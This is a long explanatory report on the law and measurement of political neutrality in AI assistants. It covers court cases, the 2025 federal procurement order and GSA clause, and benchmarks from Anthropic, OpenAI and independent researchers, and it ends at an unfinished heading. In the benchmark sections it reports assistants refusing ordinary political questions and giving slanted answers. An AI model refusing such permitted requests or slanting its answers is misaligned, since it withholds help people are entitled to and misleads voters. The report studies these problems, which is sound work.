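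Newspapers don't need a frequency, and the Court treated them differently. A Florida law gave candidates a free reply in any newspaper that attacked their record. Pat Tornillo, a union leader running for the state legislature, demanded one from the Miami Herald. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court unanimously struck down the law because it interfered with editors' choices and would encourage them to avoid controversy. Tornillo's side had argued that a handful of companies controlled what people could read. The same argument about AI developers would probably fail too, because an assistant uses no public frequency and one company's model doesn't physically prevent another company from launching its own.

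The government has more freedom to impose such rules as conditions of a tax subsidy. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), a group wanted tax-deductible donations even though it planned to lobby heavily. The Court held unanimously that Congress didn't have to subsidise lobbying, since the group could still lobby through a separate affiliate. In 2000 the D.C. Circuit applied this reasoning to the campaign ban in the case of the church that had advertised against Bill Clinton.

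But a subsidy doesn't let the government control everything the recipient says. Congress had banned editorials on public stations that took money from the Corporation for Public Broadcasting. In *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), the Court struck down the ban by five votes to four, partly because a station that got just 1% of its income from the corporation couldn't use even private money to editorialise. By analogy, Congress could pay a developer to run a neutral voter-information assistant, but it probably couldn't require a developer that got a tax break for a data centre to make all its products neutral.

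In *Civil Service Commission v. Letter Carriers* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld the Hatch Act 6–3 because the government was acting as an employer. The Court accepted that the public service should both be impartial and look impartial. An agency can decide what its own staff and tools tell the public, so this reasoning could cover a chatbot that answers taxpayers' questions for the IRS, but it doesn't cover ChatGPT when someone uses it at home.

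A general neutrality law would also have to be consistent with *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws on how large social media platforms moderate posts. The Texas law, for example, banned platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said that choosing which posts to show is a form of expression, and that a state may not interfere with it to advance "its own vision of ideological balance". A neutrality law for assistants would have much the same aim.

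### Is an assistant's answer speech?

*Moody* helps developers only if the First Amendment covers an assistant's answers, and no appeals court appears to have decided that.

Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that the First Amendment protects AI assistants' answers because developers choose the training data, set the model's goals and decide which requests it should refuse, much as editors decide what to print. Barthold, who works at TechFreedom, warns that without this protection a hostile government could order assistants not to discuss Gaza, or to treat diversity programmes as a toxic ideology.

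Sunstein (2024) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* that readers' rights are crucial, whether or not AI itself has any rights. On this view, a rule that banned one side's views from AI output would be unconstitutional. Sunstein concedes that courts haven't confirmed a right to read what an AI writes.

A neutrality duty, though, would single out political answers while treating all the views in them alike. Sunstein describes such rules, which depend on content but not on viewpoint, as a separate category. Courts sometimes uphold them. But a duty of balance would also force developers to include views they would rather leave out, which was the problem in *Tornillo*.

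In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) agrees that current law protects AI-generated content but regrets this. Mei argues that since the 1970s the Court has moved from protecting the free circulation of information, its concern in *Red Lion*, to protecting editors' control, and that companies can now use the First Amendment to block rules meant to protect democratic debate.

Others deny that the output is speech at all. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026), Anika Collier Navaroli draws on a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, who argued that language models string words together without intending to communicate. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody*, asking whether anyone with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a platform tells an AI to remove "hateful" posts and lets the AI decide which posts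 qualify.

Detailed specifications weaken this doubt. OpenAI's staff wrote out approved answers to political questions, so an answer that follows them reflects choices people made. This argument is harder to make about a slant that the developer didn't intend and may not know about, so a developer might have a stronger claim to protection for a deliberate slant than for an accidental one.

The best-known ruling left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself after talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, sued the company behind it. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the main claims go ahead, writing that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", though she let the company assert its users' right to receive it. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the decision unfortunate, and the free-speech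 group FIRE argued in a *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that Conway was wrong to rely on Barrett's opinion. According to *The Listener's First Amendment*, the parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

Also in May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to an embezzlement case. The judge applied the usual defamation law to ChatGPT's answer, including the constitutional rules on fault, and didn't need to decide whether AI output is a different kind of speech.

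In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose ruled in a case about California's restrictions on social media feeds for children. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticizes the court for protecting decisions to block content but not decisions to recommend it. If judges applied this distinction to AI assistants, a developer's choice to refuse political questions might be safer from regulation than its choice of how to answer them.

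A neutrality law would be easier to challenge under the First Amendment than the claims in the Setzer case. Setzer's mother sued over harm to her child, while a neutrality law would directly target political content, which the amendment protects most strongly. A judge who hesitated to apply the First Amendment in her case could well apply it to a neutrality law.

### Buying neutral assistants

The government has much more freedom as a customer. If an agency wants a neutral assistant for its staff, it can refuse to buy any other kind. But it can't use the contract to control what the company says elsewhere. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made health groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution in return for federal money. This limit is awkward to apply to AI because a developer usually sells much the same model to everyone, so a change made for the government may reach other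 customers.

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It directs agencies to buy only language models built in line with two principles.

- Truth-seeking: models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
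- Ideological neutrality: models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of dogmas such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the output.

The second principle has an exception for judgments that are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". An official who asks for the case against a carbon tax can therefore get a one-sided answer. But if the official asks a neutral question and the developer has secretly told the model to oppose the tax, the developer breaks the rule.

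The result is less clear if the developer has published that instruction. The order lets vendors meet the transparency part of the principle by disclosing a system prompt, a specification or test results, so an openly slanted assistant could arguably comply. That reading is hard to reconcile with the demand for neutral tools, but it resembles the FCC's old preference for open partisans over covert ones. An accidental slant is also hard to classify, because the ban on partisan judgments covers only intentional judgments.

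The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, explained in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) how to apply the order. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or system, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. They may also ask for more, such as system prompts or the results of paired-prompt tests on political topics. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

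These demands are modest, since most developers already publish much of this information. A vendor could meet the minimum without showing an agency any of its model's answers to political questions. Hickok (2026) criticises OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, then wrote its own contract clause and changed its mind several times about how much neutrality to demand.

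| Text | Names DEI? | What it requires on neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Yes | Contracts that require vendors to follow both principles |
| OMB guidance, December 2025 | No | The same, with documents as evidence |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Yes | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | No | The vendor must ensure that the model follows them |
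| GSA clause, October 2026 | No | "Reasonable efforts" at accurate, objective answers |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), omitted the exception for judgments the user asks for. It also barred models from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. A vendor could therefore have had to let its model write a partisan speech for an official, and GSA might then have counted the speech as a breach. GSA planned to run its own bias tests and didn't have to reveal how they worked.

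The June draft was stricter on neutrality (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). A vendor could no longer excuse a slanted model by pointing to its commercial efforts. GSA would have to disclose its tests, but only if it used them to penalise a vendor. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

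GSA dropped most of the neutrality language from the final clause. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments" is gone, though GSA can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". The clause took effect on October 19, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The executive order and OMB's guidance remain in force, so agencies still have to address both principles in their contracts.

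The five questions about legal regimes give different answers for the order and the clause.

| Question | Executive order | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Agencies, which pass the duty on by contract | Companies that sell AI to the government |
| What speech does it cover? | Output of the language models agencies buy | Answers to requests for facts or analysis |
| What is the test? | Truthfulness, and no intentional hidden ideology | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |
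| Over what unit? | The model and how the developer built it | The model, through automated tests |
| What is the remedy? | Termination, with the vendor paying the cost of removing the model | Suspension at any time; the vendor's removal costs capped at 25% of the order |

Unlike the older regimes, the clause requires a vendor to tell the government within seven days about a change that materially increases bias. This is useful for a product that its developer may update every few weeks.

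Under either text, a person who receives a slanted answer has little recourse. Federal users can report such an answer, but the executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

### The dispute over DEI

Critics say the order treats one side's ideas as bias. DEI is its only example of an ideological dogma, and its definition of DEI goes well beyond hiring policies to include "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Researchers study both, so a truthful answer may have to discuss them. If an official asks why lenders reject some racial groups more often than others, the truth-seeking principle would favour an answer that covers the research on discrimination, but an unsympathetic reviewer could call that part of the answer DEI.

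Defenders reply that DEI is only an example and that the rule applies to every ideology. As written, it would also stop a developer from training a model to praise Trump. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, argued when the order came out that it doesn't require or forbid any particular output. The order also describes some real failures. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the Founding Fathers. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other groups. That refusal would fail a name-swap test regardless of the tester's politics.

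The defenders are right about the wording, but much depends on who applies it. GSA's clause leaves room for the selective enforcement seen in *Big Mama Rag*, because the government can test for "other factors" of its own choosing. The order also introduces its neutrality rule by calling DEI "pervasive and destructive", which treats a disputed claim as obvious. That was one of the signs of partisanship that Burton approved in the Dimmock case.

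The later texts drop DEI, which answers part of the criticism. A vendor that lost a contract over particular views could cite the viewpoint discrimination ruling that NPR and PBS won in March 2026. The government would answer that it was funding other people's broadcasts in that case but is choosing tools for its own staff in this one. No court appears to have ruled on the AI order yet.

### States and other countries

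Missouri tried to use consumer-protection law. In July 2025 its attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after several chatbots ranked Trump last among the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey demanded internal records and suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers. Microsoft's Copilot had reportedly refused to rank anyone. Bailey left office that September, and no enforcement action appears to have followed.

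It was a weak case for a deception charge because the chatbots were asked for an opinion, and there was no correct answer. A better complaint would have compared how the chatbots treated each president's record. The demand for records was also risky for the state. In May 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking Texas's attorney general from demanding records from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, because the demand looked like retaliation for its reporting.

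State legislation has not gone much further. Texas legislators considered banning political viewpoint discrimination by AI systems in 2025, but appear to have left the ban out of the AI law they passed. Montana passed a law against political deepfakes, but a judge issued an injunction against it over viewpoint discrimination. Manney (2026) argues in *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* that the state had made criticism part of the offence.

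Outside the US, Brazil seems to have come closest to imposing a binding duty. Its electoral court adopted rules for the 2026 elections that reportedly forbid AI providers from suggesting candidates to voters, even when a voter asks. The Dutch data protection authority has made a similar request, but it isn't binding. In March 2024, after Google's Gemini gave an unflattering answer about Narendra Modi, India's technology ministry told companies that their models should not show bias or threaten the integrity of elections. Lawyers doubted that this advice was binding.

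The EU's AI Act classifies systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. It imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on these systems, but no duty to balance parties or opinions. China regulates political answers more directly, but against neutrality. Sunstein lists draft rules from 2023 that required companies to reflect "socialist core values" and banned negative statements about the nation's leaders.

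### When developers adopt the rules themselves

The First Amendment restricts governments, so a developer can adopt equal time, due impartiality or any other standard without a constitutional problem. If anything, *Moody* protects its right to do so. But the choice has to be the developer's own. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing views the government dislikes. The same issue could arise if a developer adopted a standard to escape a government investigation.

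But a voluntary rule has no outside enforcer such as the FCC or Ofcom. The developer writes the rule, interprets it and can change it at any time.

Consumer-protection law could fill some of this gap if a developer advertised neutrality but didn't deliver it, though courts have been reluctant to enforce vague promises. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a conservative video producer argued that YouTube had falsely advertised itself as a place for free expression. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because YouTube's statements were opinions, too general to count as false advertising. A lawsuit over a claim like "Our assistant is fair to all sides" would probably fail for the same reason.

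A developer could instead promise to answer matched requests about rival candidates equally often, and to publish its refusal rates. Outsiders could check that promise, and someone might be able to sue over it, which gives the developer's lawyers a reason to prefer a vaguer promise.

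## How is political neutrality in AI measured, and how do current assistants score?

Researchers usually measure political neutrality by sending an assistant many political questions and having people or another AI model judge the answers. Leading assistants do very well when the test compares matching requests from opposite sides, and recent Claude models score above 95%. They do worse when the test uses ordinary political questions, and most lean left in their answers on US issues.

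Each method resembles a different legal test.

| Method | What the tester judges | Nearest legal test |
|---|---|---|
| Paired prompts | Two answers to mirrored requests | Equal opportunities for rival candidates |
| Signs of bias | One answer, against a list of faults | The IRS's facts-and-circumstances test |
| Balanced approval | Ratings from people on both sides | The Civil Service Code's duty to keep the confidence of present and future ministers |
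| Editorial standards | One answer, under rules for that type of question | Ofcom's due impartiality |
| Perceived slant | Which side readers think an answer favours | The Hatch Act's aim that officials should look impartial |
| Voter matching | Advice to voters whose views the tester knows | Equal opportunity for parties, as in the Wahl-O-Mat case |

### Mirrored requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request in a pair might ask for an essay defending the Democrats' health care policy, and the other for an essay defending the Republicans'. Other pairs ask for stories, jokes, opinions or an evaluation of the evidence. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades the answers on three criteria.

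- Even-handedness: the two answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. Three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- Opposing perspectives: the answer acknowledges counterarguments or adds qualifications.
- Refusals: the model declines to help.

In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Llama also refused most often, at 9%. Each score is the percentage of prompt pairs that passed. The grader gives each pair a probability of being even-handed, and Anthropic's *political-neutrality-eval* sets the passing threshold at 0.5, so a pair at 0.51 counts the same as one at 0.99.

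This test is close to equal time because the grader compares the help each side gets without deciding which side is right. The test applies the name-swap rule to issues as well as candidates. But two equally inaccurate essays could pass, since none of the three criteria covers accuracy.

It is also unclear how high a model should score on opposing perspectives. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of its answers, more than any other model tested. Opposing views are useful when someone asks whether a policy works, but someone who asked for a persuasive essay may not want them.

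The comparison between companies was not quite fair because Anthropic ran Claude with a system prompt telling it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic acknowledged that such prompts can appreciably change the results. The test also covered mainly US politics, assessed one answer at a time, and gave every pair the same weight, however much voters cared about the topic.

Claude's scores have risen since then. In spring 2026, Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* scored Opus 4.7 at 95% and Sonnet 4.6 at 96%. Anthropic reported in May that Opus 4.8 was much more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) scored Claude Mythos 5.1 at 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The improvement came from how it handled requests to write funny stories with a political message or to persuade the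 user. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

The three Claude 5.5 models scored 99% on Anthropic's measure of even-handedness in October, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site, could not find how many prompt pairs or which grader Anthropic had used. It ran 36 pairs of its own on two Claude models and had a model from another company judge the answers. The two models passed between 34 and 36 pairs. This is a weak check because a model that is even-handed only 90% of the time could still pass all 36 by luck.

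Scores this high make it hard to tell good models apart. They also can't be reliably compared across releases, because Anthropic updates the evaluation between them.

### Five signs of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores each answer separately. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A charged liberal question about immigration contains the phrase "racist border militarization", and its conservative counterpart contains the claim that the country "is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, then checks each answer for five kinds of bias.

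- User invalidation: the answer dismisses the user's political view, for example by putting their words in scare quotes.
- User escalation: it repeats and amplifies the user's political stance.
- Personal political expression: it presents a political opinion as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage: it emphasises one side although the user didn't ask for a one-sided answer.
- Political refusal: it declines a political question without a good reason.

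The grader scores each of the five kinds of bias, then gives an overall score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The IRS similarly considers several factors to decide whether something counts as campaign intervention. Some of the five kinds would also breach legal duties. Under the fairness doctrine, asymmetric coverage would breach the duty of balance, and refusals would breach the duty of coverage.

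OpenAI's older models had bias scores of 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. These scores are hard to judge because even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. They are more useful for comparing models or finding where bias appears. Bias appeared mostly in answers to charged questions, usually as personal opinion, one-sided coverage or escalation.

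Charged liberal questions biased the models' answers more than charged conservative ones did. The models might agree more readily with liberals, but the questions were not exact opposites. The liberal question about the border mentions children dying, while the conservative one proposes using the military. A paired-prompt test controls for such differences better, though real users rarely phrase their questions as exact opposites.

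OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That share is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The evaluation also excludes web search, which an assistant needs for most questions about a current election.

### Approval from both sides

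Both companies' tests rely on an AI model to recognise bias. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked people instead. They precisely defined and tested the standard of maximum equal approval, which Stray had proposed earlier.

Let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the approval that two opposing groups give to answer y to question x. The first step is to discard any answer that could be made more acceptable to one group at no cost to the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, P(x). The neutral answer, y*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap in approval:

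y* = argmin over y in P(x) of |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

Suppose five answers to a question about gun control received these invented scores.

| Answer | Supporters of stricter laws | Opponents | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for stricter laws | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Argues against them | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Leans towards stricter laws | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.12 | Yes |
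| Gives each side's case | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Refuses | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | No |

The refusal has the smallest gap, but it is not on the frontier because both groups prefer the answer that gives each side's case.

For the study, the researchers chose 20 divisive US issues and took 200 questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some heated. They collected five models' default answers and had GPT-5.4 write three more answers to each question, one favoring each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side. The 7,434 participants gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. Approval scores range from 0, if everyone strongly disapproved, to 1, if everyone strongly approved.

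| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues where it was on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% |

Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, even though they disagreed on the issue. The balanced answer was the most neutral by this definition on 60% of the issues. GPT-5.4's default answers leaned furthest left, but it also wrote the balanced answers, so its slant did not come from an inability to present the other side.

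Grok's results show why equal approval alone isn't enough. Its average scores from liberals and conservatives were almost equal, but on nearly every issue another answer did better with one side and at least as well with the other. The averages also hid differences between issues, since liberals approved of its answers more than conservatives did on abortion and less on deportation.

People gave answers that took their own side an average approval rating of about 0.75. They rated balanced answers less than 10% lower on average, but on abortion, conservatives rated them 26% lower. Some participants objected to hearing the other side at all, including one who wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

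The Civil Service Code sets a similar test, but officials have to guess what future ministers would think of them, while an AI developer can ask people on both sides what they think of its assistant.

### Can approval reward an evasive or false answer?

A refusal fails this definition only if the researchers also tested a better answer. They compared eight answers to each question, so they could not know whether a much better one was possible. A vague answer could rank highest if every specific answer angered one side. But participants complained about generic talking points, which gives developers some reason to avoid them.

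False answers are a more serious problem. Suppose one side of a dispute rejects a well-established fact. An answer that states the fact scores 0.75 with one side and 0.50 with the other, while an answer that leaves it out scores 0.66 and 0.64. Both are on the frontier, and the formula selects the answer without the fact. An error that both sides believe is even less likely to lower an answer's score. If supporters and opponents of foreign aid both overestimate how much the government spends on it, neither will object to an inflated figure.

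Stray and colleagues accept that approval does not make an answer true. They limited the study to questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They still expect the method to encourage accuracy, because each side has reason to object to misleading arguments from the other. This is plausible when an error hurts one side and its supporters notice, but the researchers have not tested it. A developer would be safer checking the facts first and comparing approval only among accurate answers, much as Ofcom treats due accuracy and due impartiality as separate duties.

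Someone must also decide which groups count as a side. The researchers suggest grouping the population by opinion, so that if an answer has room for k positions, it represents any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. An answer with room for four positions would have to include a view that a quarter of people share. A party with 5% support would have no guarantee of inclusion unless the answer had room for at least 20 positions.

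### An editorial code for AI

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) relies on experts instead of public opinion. Forum AI, the company behind the benchmark, interviewed senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals about how they judge political information, and turned their methods into written standards. The benchmark has 3,135 prompts, about a third of which concern current events. About half of the prompts come from places where people discuss politics online, and the rest come from experts or are synthetic.

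The neutrality test first sorts each prompt by type, and each type has its own standards. The table gives a possible example of each.

| Type of prompt | Example | What a neutral answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | "What is the federal minimum wage?" | States the fact without a partisan frame |
| Directed | "Write an op-ed for a higher minimum wage." | Carries out the request faithfully |
| Loaded | "Why do Republicans hate workers?" | Corrects the premise without overcorrecting |
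| Normative | "Should we raise the minimum wage?" | Balances the main positions |
| Open-ended | "Tell me about the minimum wage." | Avoids one-sided framing disguised as nuance |

This is close to Ofcom's due impartiality, and it avoids attaching an unwanted rebuttal to the op-ed.

The experts applied the standards fairly consistently. On about 160 answers held back for testing, their agreement was 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.83), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, then applied the standards to about 12,500 answers from the May 2026 versions of four models.

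| Model | Neutral answers | Answers with no false claims | Direction of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 4.9 left for each one right |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 12.7 left for each one right |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 74.8% | 91.1% | 15.5 left for each one right |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 4.2 right for each one left |

The ratios cover only answers that failed and had a clear political direction. Claude passed on 82.2% of its answers, so its ratio of 12.7 doesn't mean that most of them lean left. Direction is also harder to judge than neutrality, and the experts agreed on it slightly less (0.65).

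ChatGPT made the fewest false claims but failed the neutrality test more often than Gemini or Claude. Accurate facts can still give a slanted picture, as they did in the land conservation charity's voter guide. The accuracy figures are less reliable than the neutrality figures. Experts' agreement on whether a claim was true was only 0.39, and the AI judge tended to reject claims that the experts accepted. An answer also fails if it contains a single false claim, which penalises models that make more claims, and Claude averaged 17 per answer while ChatGPT averaged about 14.

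NewsBench's biggest weakness is that its full decision charts are proprietary. Wilde and colleagues publish the types of prompt and some of the principles, but a developer whose model fails can't check every step that led to the verdict, whereas a broadcaster accused of bias can at least read the Broadcasting Code. The advantage of secrecy is that developers can't train their models to pass the exact test.

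### What readers see as slant

*Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025), the largest study of how people perceive slant, showed Americans anonymous answers from different models and asked about the answers' political slant. It collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people on 24 models and 30 topics, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. One widely used model seemed to lean left on 24 of the 30 topics.

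People saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the slant people saw and made Republicans modestly more interested in using the models.

The Supreme Court accepted a similar concern when it upheld the Hatch Act, reasoning that people may lose confidence in officials who seem partisan. But an answer that seems slanted isn't necessarily unfair, because readers might see accurate facts as slanted. Westwood and colleagues don't think this explains their results, since their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values. They caution, though, that perceived slant is only one of several criteria for judging political content. On more factual questions, a developer who tried only to reduce perceived slant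 could remove facts that one party dislikes.

In June 2026, The Washington Post published a test that used questions from this research to examine the content of chatbots' answers. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question and only right-leaning arguments on one. Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Even Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often on average. The test also covered Claude, DeepSeek and a chatbot called Arya, according to Vivek (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*.

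Measuring neutrality by counting which sides appear in an answer is close to how the FCC applied the fairness doctrine. But under this method, a weak argument counts as much as a strong one, and an assistant gets no credit for leaving out a plainly false claim.

### Chatbots as voting aids

A tester who knows a voter's views can check whether an assistant's voting advice fits them. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok 1,500 fictitious voter profiles and asked for the three parties that best fitted each one, according to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025).

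Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reported that the far-right PVV received about 30% of the chatbots' voting recommendations and the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA about 25%. The chatbots tended to move voters on each side towards that side's dominant party. University of Amsterdam's *Don’t ask AI for election advice* (2025) adds that D66 and the VVD rarely came up, and that the CDA and three smaller parties almost never appeared.

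This is stronger evidence of unfairness than a rating of slant, because it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of the political centre. If a voter agrees with the CDA on everything, an assistant that recommends the PVV has made a mistake. The Cologne court had a similar concern about the Wahl-O-Mat, whose design disadvantaged lesser-known parties. The unfairness didn't have to be intentional in either case. The Dutch authority attributed the results to how chatbots work, not to deliberate bias, according to TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*.

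A Swedish study reached a more favourable conclusion by testing a different task. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. They classified each text as positive, negative or neutral towards the proposal, and compared the results with the parties' positions in the autumn 2026 election.

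No party clearly benefited, and most models were near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT wrote mostly neutral texts, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. The study doesn't show that the models would give Swedish voters good advice, because an assistant can write moderate opinion pieces and still match voters to the wrong parties.

### Why a model can pass one test and fail another

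Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% on Anthropic's paired prompts but 82.2% on NewsBench. GPT models produced mostly neutral texts in Sweden, but American readers rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted. These results are compatible because the tests cover different behaviour and sometimes different model versions.

Suppose an assistant receives three requests about the minimum wage.

1. A user asks for an essay in favour of raising it, and another user asks for an essay against. The assistant writes two equally good essays, so it passes a paired-prompt test.
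2. A user asks, "Should we raise the minimum wage?" The assistant gives three arguments for and none against. It fails a test of balance, although it could easily have written the other side.
3. A user describes their views on wages, taxes and housing, and asks which party fits them. The assistant names the largest party on their side of politics, although a smaller one fits better. It fails as a voting aid, although the answer contains no political argument.

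The first request tests whether the assistant serves each side equally when asked, which would matter most to a campaign volunteer. The second matters more to an undecided voter, who may never think to ask for the opposing essay. A developer can therefore report a very high even-handedness score even though many users get one-sided answers.

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that placing models on a single left–right line is insufficient. Stray and colleagues found support for this in their participants' views on labour unions and the death penalty, which had little to do with where people stood on the main liberal–conservative line. An answer could therefore be unfair to one side of those disputes without looking left-wing or right-wing.

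### Developers grading themselves

A developer that tests its own model chooses the questions, the definition of bias, the grader and which results to publish. Wilde and colleagues argue that AI companies are poorly placed to evaluate their own outputs. They have an interest in saying so, since Forum AI builds independent evaluations, but AI companies do have a conflict of interest. They also object that OpenAI derived its criteria partly from its own models' answers, which makes the evaluation circular. The criteria might miss a kind of bias that never stood out in those answers.

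*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, an article on the evaluation, questions the use of GPT-5 to grade GPT-5, because OpenAI trained the grader on sources full of opinions. If the grader and the model learned the same assumptions, the grader may not flag a slanted answer. IRS officials made this kind of mistake when they demanded balance only from groups outside the political mainstream.

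Anthropic can defend its benchmark better than OpenAI can. It published its prompts and grading instructions, so Stray and colleagues are too harsh when they call the companies' benchmarks proprietary. It also reported results in which two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time.

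Agreement between AI graders doesn't prove that they are right, because they may make the same mistakes. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Graders can also disagree about evasive answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs of answers that Claude failed but GPT-5 passed, even though an answer in the pair had not engaged with the request.

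Andrew Hall, who co-wrote the perceived-slant study, argues in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that technology executives will in effect decide their models' ideological direction until better tools exist. Independent testing would help, but such tests can also be hard to check, as NewsBench shows. An outside tester could publish its standards and most of its questions, keep the rest secret so that developers can't train on them, and use human judges from both sides to check the AI grader.

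## What would a model specification drafted from these rules say?

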